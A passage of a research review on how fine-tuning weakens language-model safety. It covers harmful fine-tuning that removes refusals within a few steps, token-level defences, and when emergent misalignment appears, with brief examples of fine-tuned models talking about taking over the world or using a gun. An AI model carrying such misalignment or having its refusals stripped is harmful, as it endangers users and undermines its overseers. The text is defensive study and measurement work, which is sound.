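plus terms of order $\eta^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.14. The early positions have no such limit, so they can change much more. After the step, the same argument applies again with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, and Lyu and colleagues extend it to a fixed number of steps at a small enough learning rate. The result covers supervised training on refusals and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

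The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5. That makes $\epsilon$ about 0.5 and $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ about 1. Since $\|A\|_F$ is below 1 for any probabilities, the bound no longer rules anything out. Lyu and colleagues present the measurement as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

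Their theorem also concerns the safety training of a base model, so applying it to later harmful fine-tuning requires a further inference. The assumption covers harmful answers as well as refusals, so the base model should be able to continue a harmful answer easily once it has begun. If safety training leaves that ability mostly intact, the loss during harmful fine-tuning will be high on the first words of the answer and low afterwards, which is the pattern Qi and colleagues observed.

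Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning by a different argument. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position $t$ is the average covariance between $h_t$ and the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$. If the opening already determines whether the answer will be harmful, the choice of token $t$ cannot change $h_t$, so the covariance is zero and the position receives no signal. A model that sometimes switches to refusing halfway through an answer would still receive a signal there, because the opening does not fully determine the harm.

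Other training can have its largest effect after the first words of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow, but it also presents a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The changes to that model's probabilities were spread across the assessment and were largest near the decision.

### Holding the first tokens in place

If the early tokens account for most of the damage, keeping their probabilities close to the original values during fine-tuning should prevent most of it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by a weight:

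$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\big(\beta_t\,[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)]\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the target token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint. At the start of training, the model is identical to the original, so the weight is 1. The weight shrinks as training makes the target token more likely than it was in the original model. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a target token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that.

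The constrained runs also used ten steps of warmup, so Qi and colleagues tested the loss and the warmup separately. The figures are attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose initial rate was 1.5%.

| Training data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warmup | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| SAMSum summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
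| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

On harmful data, warmup alone had no effect, and the constraint accounted for most of the reduction in the rate. With the weak setting of 0.1 at every position, the rate was 86.2%, so nearly all of the constraint's effect came from the stronger settings on just five tokens. The strong setting of 2 at every position kept the rate at 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned on school maths problems with that setting reached an accuracy of 2.1%, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss.

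The SAMSum results fit the explanation less well, because warmup alone removed most of the damage and the constraint alone removed almost none. Harm from ordinary data may depend as much on how abrupt the first updates are as on which tokens they affect.

Qi and colleagues also tried making the safety training deeper by training the chat model on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a refusal often followed the beginning of a harmful answer. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples then raised the attack success rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without the deeper training, so the change weakened the attack but did not come close to preventing it.

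In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) protect specific tokens regardless of where they occur. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base version and picked the 50 tokens whose probabilities had risen most in safe replies to harmful questions, including "I", "cannot" and "provide". Their method, PACT, penalizes a model during fine-tuning if its probabilities for these tokens drift from a reference based on the original model.

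They tested it on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, for three epochs in batches of two. That is about 7,500 steps, far more than the first few dozen. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. AG News is a news-sorting task and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2024 constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
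| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AG News | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, GSM8K | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

The constrained loss from 2024 did much worse here than in its original tests, possibly because of the length of the runs. The loss's weights shrink but never reach zero, so small movements can add up over thousands of steps.

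PACT's success is weaker evidence that a few tokens matter than it first appears. Wang and colleagues added its parts one at a time on AG News. A penalty on the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73.0%, and restricting it to the 50 tokens lowered this only to 69.0%. Weighting the most safety-related tokens more heavily lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference predictions. The original model can also assign less probability to refusal tokens after the start of a harmful answer, which makes its predictions there a poor reference for safe behaviour. PACT therefore mixes in predictions the original model makes without the user's request. The need for this correction still fits the idea that the original model's safety was shallow.

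### Damage beyond the opening

In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied how harmful fine-tuning affects the rest of a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples, apparently for five steps as in the 2023 study. At the first token, the average logit for "Sorry" fell by 10.3 and that for "Here" rose by 3.7, so the odds of "Sorry" relative to "Here" fell by a factor of about a million.

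They then forced the fine-tuned model to begin with a refusal. Even with refusals of up to 50 tokens, it still produced unsafe text at about half its usual rate. If fine-tuning had damaged only the opening, a forced refusal should have made the model mostly safe again, as it did the base model, which never had safety training. The comparison is rough because the base-model test used different requests and a different judge, but harmful fine-tuning seems to have weakened the model's tendency to finish a refusal as well as to start one.

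Emergent misalignment is harder to explain this way, because models are usually tested for it with questions they should answer, not refuse. A good answer and a bad one can begin with the same words, so the loss of a refusal opening can't explain the difference between them.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the training tokens that matter in this case. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice, 8.6% of its replies to eight non-medical questions were misaligned. They then repeated the training but excluded from the loss the 40% of tokens whose probabilities had risen most in an earlier fine-tune on bad medical advice. The rate fell to 0.4%, compared with 8.0% when they excluded a random 40%. The tokens with the largest rises included "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", which made the bad advice sound more certain than it should.

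This experiment used a very small model, with only one run per condition. The chosen tokens also tended to be the hardest to predict, so removing them reduced the total loss more than removing random tokens did. Even so, words that express unwarranted certainty can occur anywhere in an answer and have no special connection to refusing. How quickly a model loses its refusal openings is therefore a poor guide to how soon this broader misalignment will appear.

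## The view that broad misalignment comes late in training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several open models on coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards GPT-4o talked about harming people and taking over the world in reply to questions unrelated to programming, although the training data contained no such talk.

Schreiber and Goldstein give the most detailed account of when broad misalignment appears. In their experiments, a model first learned to write insecure code and became broadly misaligned only as training continued. They conclude that overtraining causes the misalignment and that stopping early can usually prevent it. Their evidence is fairly good for insecure code, but their results with bad medical advice look quite different.

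### What the insecure-code experiment found

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code framed as educational. Neither control produced broad misalignment, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment. Flawed code apparently isn't enough by itself to cause it, and whether the user wanted the flaws also matters.

Two other studies found the same contrast. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on incorrect advice in various fields, but not after training on correct advice in those fields. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues paired the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or harmless answers. Across four small models, 7.4% to 26.4% of replies to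 general questions were misaligned after training on the dangerous answers, and at most 0.46% after training on the harmless ones.

The measured size of the effect depends on the test questions. Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave misaligned replies about 20% of the time on eight questions they chose after seeing that the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

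Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that 7.5% of replies to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Most of the difference came from two questions, which asked the model for its wish and what it would do as ruler of the world. On a 100-point alignment scale, the model trained on insecure code scored about 30 points lower on each of these, but only 2.6 points lower when a user complained of boredom. A test built from the most revealing questions would probably detect a change at an earlier step.

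The same GPT-4o model still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. A model can therefore become misaligned on ordinary questions while its refusals stay almost intact. The early collapse of refusal under harmful fine-tuning is compatible with the late onset of broad misalignment under insecure code, because the two findings concern different behaviours and different training data.

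### Twelve open models, checkpoint by checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, using the 43-step schedule described earlier. They repeated this with a second random seed, though one model had results for only one seed.

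To test for misalignment, the researchers wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power, and had each model complete every sentence three times. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun.

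A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for full alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly measured how much lower the insecure-code version of a model scored on average than the other version. This comparison controls for the damage that fine-tuning on any code would do. They counted a run as misaligned if the difference was statistically significant.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned with both seeds. Three other models were misaligned with one seed, and the rest with neither. Larger models tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 models and GPT-4o, but that figure depends heavily on a few very large models.

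For the seven misaligned runs, they then looked for the latest checkpoint at which the gap was not yet significant, and called it safe. They also measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then. If $C$ is a model's score for writing secure code on held-out problems, the share of the task learned by step $t$ is

$$\frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0 - C_{\text{final}}}$$

The score falls as the model learns to write insecure code, so the share is 0% at the start and 100% at the end.

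| Run | Gap at the end (points) | Last safe step | Examples processed by then | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 3.06 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 4.42 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 1.02 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 1.21 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 2.06 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
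| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 2.29 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 1.00 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint. The figure was above 90% in five of the seven runs, so stopping at that checkpoint would have given most of the coding skill without measurable misalignment. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply.

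The onset step can vary with the random seed, even for the same model. The last safe step for Qwen3-235B was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other.

In *BLOCK-EM*, a defence against misalignment held for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several epochs. This fits the idea that broad misalignment depends on the length of training, though it doesn't show that the model learned the task before becoming broadly misaligned.

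### Why step 8 is both early and late

"Late" can mean late in the count of steps, after most of the task has been learned, or after other behaviours have changed. Step 8 is early by the first measure, because it is less than a fifth of the way through the run. Llama-2 answered 88% of harmful requests after a similar number of steps, six, in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The two runs differ much more in the number of examples, since DeepSeek-V3.1 had processed 1,024 different pieces of code by step 8 and the Llama-2 run used 100 harmful examples.

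Step 8 is late relative to task learning, because by then DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task with one seed and all of it with the other. Step 36, the last safe step for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, is late both relative to task learning and in number of steps. The average of 93% is therefore a much better guide to the order of events than to the steps at which they occur.

The result for GPT-4o suggests that this order does not depend on measuring training in steps. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not look for a safe checkpoint. Instead, they split the data and fine-tuned on one part after another. They measured no change when the parts were small and missed the transition when the parts were large.

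Instead they used the much lower learning rate described earlier, which removed most of the misalignment but little of the coding skill. The gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. GPT-4o's weights evidently need to change much less for it to learn insecure coding than to become broadly misaligned. But this evidence comes from comparing finished models at only one reduced learning rate, so it doesn't show how the models changed during training.

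### What a safe checkpoint can hide

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real but too small to detect against the random variation in the scores. For example, Llama-3.1-70B ended its first run with a gap of 0.99 points and a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so it counted as unaffected. Qwen3-30B-Base ended its second run with almost the same gap, 1.00 points, but counted as misaligned because its scores varied less.

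The problem is worse for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Its gap of 1.34 points in the first run was not significant, although it was larger than either of Qwen3-235B's gaps. In the second run, a gap of 2.29 points had a p-value of 0.010, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the scores at earlier checkpoints varied as much, a checkpoint with a gap of up to about 1.7 points could have been counted as safe. The late onset at step 36 may therefore partly reflect a noisy test.

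The search rule also tends to place the onset of misalignment too late. Schreiber and Goldstein started at the final checkpoint and worked backwards until they found one without a significant gap. If misalignment began at step 12 but the test missed it by chance at step 28, the rule would give 28 as the last safe step. The checkpoint spacing adds a smaller uncertainty, because the true onset could fall anywhere in the few steps after the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein describe saving a checkpoint every five steps, but all the safe steps for insecure code are multiples of four.

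Harsher prompts reveal changes that the ordinary test misses. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts such as an instruction to be evil. Under that prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 36% of the time in the version trained on secure code, 45% in the early-stopped version and 74% in the fully trained version. Most of the increase therefore came after the early-stopped checkpoint.

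Under three hostile prompts, by contrast, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. The fully trained version did so 52% to 53% of the time, and the version trained on secure code 21% to 27%. Training on insecure code had therefore already changed this model considerably by its supposedly safe checkpoint.

Nghiem and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead of a significance test. They define onset as the first checkpoint at which more than 6% of scorable replies are misaligned. They chose 6% because it worked well for an automatic monitor they were building, in tests on a separate set of runs. It lies between the about 1.4% that the original models could reach by chance and the about 8% at which misalignment became noticeable. A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every model, but they asked only 72 questions per checkpoint and sampled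 one reply to each. Four misaligned replies would fall below the threshold and five would exceed it, so a single reply could move the onset by ten steps, the interval between tested checkpoints.

### Bad advice acts sooner

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. Broad misalignment came within a few steps. The last safe step was between 1 and 4 for 11 of the models, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. Misalignment also came early relative to learning the task, since by the last safe step the training loss had completed only 38.6% of its total fall on average, and no more than 72.4% in any model.

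Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter. Their test includes sentences about harm and human safety, which overlap with dangerous medical advice much more than with insecure code. Some of the early effect may simply be the model applying what it was trained to do to a related subject.

The two percentages are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The 93% for code comes from a test of whether the model writes insecure programs, while the 38.6% for medicine comes from the training loss. The test score can reach its ceiling once the model reliably writes insecure code, but the loss keeps falling as the model assigns higher probability to each training token. A code run might therefore look less complete at step 8 if it were measured by its loss.

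In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on a range of narrow datasets. In most cases, lower training loss went with more misalignment, and the relationship was roughly logarithmic. If the same relationship holds within a single run, small falls in loss late in training could add a lot of misalignment, since halving the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 would add as much as halving it from 1 to 0.5.

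They also tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, hoping to find a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. As they used more test questions, the apparent differences between schedules shrank to almost nothing. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also found that misbehaviour outside the training subject rose predictably with misbehaviour inside it. These patterns are hard to reconcile with a clean division between learning the task and becoming misaligned. They suggest that both usually happen together, perhaps at different speeds.

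Nghiem and colleagues' experiments with bad advice show how much the unit matters. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples for two epochs, or about 125 steps. All 24 runs on risky financial advice or subtle professional misinformation crossed the 6% threshold. On average, about nine of the 13 checkpoints in each run were above it, so the average first crossing came no later than the fifth checkpoint, around step 40 or 50.

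Step 50 would fall after the end of Schreiber and Goldstein's 43-step run. But these models processed about 16 examples per step, so by step 50 they had been trained on only about 800 examples, fewer than DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on at its last safe checkpoint. Misalignment that appears after more steps can therefore have taken fewer examples to emerge.

These runs also weaken the claim that only very large models are susceptible. No model under 200 billion parameters was consistently misaligned after training on insecure code, but models twenty times smaller became misaligned in every run when trained on bad advice. The late onset with insecure code may be partly due to that dataset, which is less directly connected to general bad behaviour.

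### A turn in a small adapter

Some researchers have looked for the onset inside the weights. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest change that would cause broad misalignment. They trained a single rank-1 LoRA adapter in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At rank 1, the matrices $A$ and $B$ are single vectors, and for an input $x$ the adapter adds

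$$\alpha\,(A \cdot x)\,B$$

to the layer's output. $A$ determines how strongly an input triggers the adapter, and $B$ is the direction it adds. This was enough to misalign 9.5% of replies after training on dangerous sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice.

Because the adapter is so small, its path through training is easy to follow. Turner and colleagues found a narrow transition during which the adapter's vector rotated towards a new direction, and they linked this to a sharp change from aligned to misaligned behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the turn. If $v_t$ is the vector at step $t$, compare its position five steps earlier with its position five steps later, both seen from $v_t$:

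$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The quantity is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angled turn, and +1 for a complete reversal, so a spike marks a sudden change of direction. It excludes very small movements because their direction is mostly noise.

A transition of this kind would support the idea that broad misalignment begins at a distinct moment, after an initial period of learning. It would not show that the model had finished learning the task by then, because the measure describes the shape of the training path, not what the model has learned. The transition may also be hard to reproduce, since Rao and colleagues used a similar set-up and found a spike near step 200 that did not track misaligned behaviour.

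Their step 200 came after roughly 1,600 examples, about as many as DeepSeek-V3.1 had processed by step 12.

### Which behaviours change first

Misalignment can also appear later than other changes in a model's output. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, divided the overall change in output into separate behaviours. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A test for any change in the output would then show a much earlier onset than a test for misalignment. Part of the delay could arise because a small component of the shift is harder to measure than a large one.

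In the workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data and tested it every two steps. For each subject, they used normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned datasets. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 100 for hallucination, meaning made-up or unsupported claims, and for malice.

With misaligned medical data, hallucination rose from step 2, the first checkpoint. Malice began to rise at steps 14 to 16, and by step 20 its score was 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Hallucination and malice both stayed near zero with normal data. Malice rose later than hallucination, but still within the first 4% of training, after roughly 250 examples.

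The size of the delay between hallucination and malice is uncertain, though their order is much better supported. According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment*, hallucination came 18 to 22 checkpoints before malice, which would be 36 to 44 steps at two steps per checkpoint. But the onsets, at step 2 for hallucination and steps 14 to 16 for malice, are only six or seven checkpoints apart, and the two scores peaked at overlapping times.

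Park and colleagues suggest that hallucination appears before malice because the model already learned to produce false claims in pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to remove a restraint. Malice would require fine-tuning to reverse more deeply trained behaviour. They did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that bad medical advice consists largely of false claims, so a rise in hallucination may mostly show that the model is learning its training data. In that case, hallucination appearing before malice is another example of the model learning its task before becoming more broadly misaligned.

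The mathematical data fit either account. Hallucination scores rose above 60 while malice scores stayed below 0.75, so a rise in hallucination is not a sure warning of malice, even if it usually comes first when both occur.

Schreiber and Goldstein make a third comparison, between misalignment and loss of truthfulness. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common false beliefs. They expected truthfulness to decline before misalignment appeared, because secretly inserting security flaws is a kind of deception. Five fine-tuning runs on insecure code showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

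| Run | Last safe step, misalignment | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 32 |

Truthfulness declined first in only one of the five runs. In that run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 5.9% of the coding task when its truthfulness began to fall. In three others, misalignment was detectable first. Any difference in sensitivity between the two tests could explain gaps of a few steps, but probably not gaps of 24 and 33 steps in opposite directions. These runs do not reveal a general order in which behaviours fail.

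## The view that training settings and measurement produce much of the effect

Every step count so far depends on a learning rate, a batch size, a set of test questions and a judge. Some researchers think these choices account for much of the reported damage. They think fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken a model's safety, and that the size and speed of any loss depend on settings many papers don't examine. The evidence for this view is fairly good for harmless training data but much weaker for harmful data.

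### Gentler training on ordinary data

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) make the main case against the usual training settings in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly instruction dataset, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 8 on each of two processors. Afterwards the model gave unsafe replies to 15.96% of 520 harmful requests, according to a keyword test.

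They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update. The model learns more slowly under gentler settings, so they trained it for more epochs in those runs. The best combination lowered the unsafe rate to 4.62%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well it follows instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the lower unsafe rate was not merely a result of learning less. With Alpaca, the unsafe rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, and the MT-Bench score dropped slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67.

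The fall from 16% to 5% probably overstates the improvement. The keyword test counts any reply that contains "illegal" or "unethical" as safe. When GPT-4o rated the same models' harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34. Kim and colleagues also ran their sweep on the same 520 requests, and the gain was smaller on other tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests written to get around refusals, the unsafe rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The tuned model also answered 74.8% of harmless requests, down from 80.5%, so part of its extra safety may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

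The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the settings. Training on about 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, produced no unsafe replies, and after training on 50,000, 0.19% of replies were unsafe. Fine-tuning on ordinary data therefore doesn't always damage refusal. But Dolly, which has about as many examples as the smaller ORCA set, caused far more damage, which suggests that settings aren't the whole explanation.

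### How each setting changes the distance moved

Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights within which random changes leave refusal intact. The idea comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes safety as constant inside the basin and collapsing abruptly at its edge. A run with larger updates would reach the edge in fewer steps, and a run with small enough updates might never reach it.

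The learning rate has the most direct effect, since halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance.

Batch size has a less direct effect. If random differences between batches dominate the gradient, a batch four times as large should move the weights about half as far in an epoch at a fixed learning rate. In general, a batch $k$ times as large gives $k$ times fewer updates per epoch, while Adam's typical update stays about the same length. The part of the gradient that all the batches share becomes $\sqrt{k}$ times stronger relative to the noise, so the movement it causes over an epoch shrinks by a factor of $k/\sqrt{k} = \sqrt{k}$. The random part of the movement shrinks by the same factor, because it grows with the square root of the number of updates.

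Gradient accumulation combines the gradients of several small batches into one update. Four accumulated batches of 8 have almost the same effect as one batch of 32, so the sweeps of batch size and accumulation largely test the same thing.

Kim and colleagues also tried averaging the weights over time. If $\theta_t$ is the model after step $t$, the averaged model is

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

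Here $\eta$ is the share kept from the previous average, not the learning rate. The average starts at the original model's weights and lags behind the current weights as training changes them. This method lowered the unsafe rate on Dolly to 2.70%, with an MT-Bench score of 4.33.

However, the formula does not explain such a large effect. If the weights move steadily, the average trails them by $\eta/(1-\eta)$ steps. Kim and colleagues give $\eta$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the average trails by only a third of a step, and the original weights make up less than 0.1% of the average after six steps. With $\eta = 0.99$, the lag would be 99 steps, enough to hold a model near its starting point throughout the first few dozen. Either the training also used the average in another way or the equation is incomplete.

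Two simpler tests support the link between larger weight changes and loss of safety. Among the fine-tuned models, those whose weights had changed more had higher unsafe rates. Adding random noise to the original weights also removed refusal before it lowered the MT-Bench score much. Safety had disappeared by the time the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.004.

That noise is much larger than the weight changes in the fastest harmful runs. The five-step run on ten harmful examples could move a typical weight by at most about a sixteenth as much as the noise did. A small change in a harmful direction can evidently do more damage than a large random one. *AsFT* (2025) likewise found that the safe region of Llama-2-7B is much narrower along harmful directions than along the direction of the model's original safety training.

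### When slower training has a cost

Smaller updates may protect a model mainly in the early part of a run. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, studied how fine-tuning damages general abilities. They proved that one step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$ and current loss $L$, can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

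$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. At a fixed learning rate, the main term is four times as large at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 0.25, so the limit is loosest early in training. It is only an upper limit, and the proof relies on large gradients making large updates, which Adam mostly prevents at the first step.

They used the result to design a schedule that makes the learning rate inversely proportional to $\sqrt{L}$, and tested it with AdamW. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors.

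| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Rate adjusted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

Lowering the learning rate alone protected old abilities but considerably reduced performance on the new task. Kim and colleagues saw little such reduction, perhaps because a chat model learns few new facts from Dolly and Alpaca. Prashant and colleagues did not test refusal, so their schedule may not protect it equally well.

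### Tests that misread a fine-tuned model

Measuring behaviour would still be a problem even with a correct account of the weights. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five ordinary datasets. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs and tested it on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. For four of the datasets they also measured task accuracy, since a developer would normally choose the checkpoint that performs best.

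Two of those datasets require very short answers. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ of true-or-false questions. After training on ARC, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. Many of the replies were incoherent, often only a single letter, yet Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these as unsafe.

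In one case, a Llama model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard marked this reply as unsafe, although the reply gave no help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how predictable the replies are to another language model, since very unpredictable text is often incoherent.

The other two tasks, school maths and science questions with written reasoning, call for longer answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks had no consistent effect on safety. At the most accurate checkpoints, the harmful rate rose in four of the eight combinations of model and task and fell in the other four. No increase exceeded two percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after maths training.

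The answer could also depend on which set of requests the researchers used. After maths training, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. Changing the judge could reverse a trend too. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca and similar data, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful replies over the five epochs, while a judge that checked whether the model complied flagged more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that two judges largely agreed on when a model refused harmless requests but differed substantially on when it complied with harmful ones.

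These results provide little evidence about the first few dozen steps. The smallest dataset took at least 138 steps per epoch, so the first checkpoint came well after them. Harm generally rose during the first two epochs and then declined, but the rise could have begun anywhere in the first epoch.

### Identical settings, different results

Chance also affects the measurements. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized samples of Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models after every epoch on 440 harmful requests. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

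That gap is probably too large to come from sampling alone, so the seed must also have changed the model. If five models had the same true rate of about 78%, their scores on 440 requests would typically span less than five points. But replies from a single model varied too. One model rebuked the user for a racist request in one reply and fulfilled it in another.

A nine-point gap between seeds could easily shift the onset step, especially if a run crosses the threshold slowly. But it is too small to explain a rise from 0.3% to 50%, or from 6.2% to 75.4%.

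Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose substantially above the starting level in every run with an open model. This seems to conflict with the mixed results from maths and science data, possibly because Dolly and Alpaca are broad instruction datasets. The choice of models may also explain the difference. The researchers call them instruction-tuned but link to the versions without chat training, so the size of the increase may not carry over to chat models.

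The studies also disagree about longer training. In Fraser and colleagues' runs, harm stayed level or increased with further epochs. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, which used a learning rate ten times as high, harm usually fell after the second epoch. Kim and colleagues had suggested that a low learning rate lets a model settle into a safer state during longer training. The other two results don't fit that suggestion, although they come from different models and tests.

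### A recovery that depended on answer length

Features of the data can also create a false impression of speed. Rao and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the safe advice appeared to reverse the misalignment by step 5, after 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

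They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and they concluded that answer length largely explained the rapid recovery. They did not establish why length matters, but longer answers contain more training tokens, so 40 safe examples may have trained the model more than 40 risky ones.

The timing is also uncertain because Rao and colleagues describe testing every 25th checkpoint, which is hard to reconcile with a result at step 5. The length-matched runs still showed realignment, so the control casts more doubt on how fast the recovery was and how long it lasted than on whether it happened.

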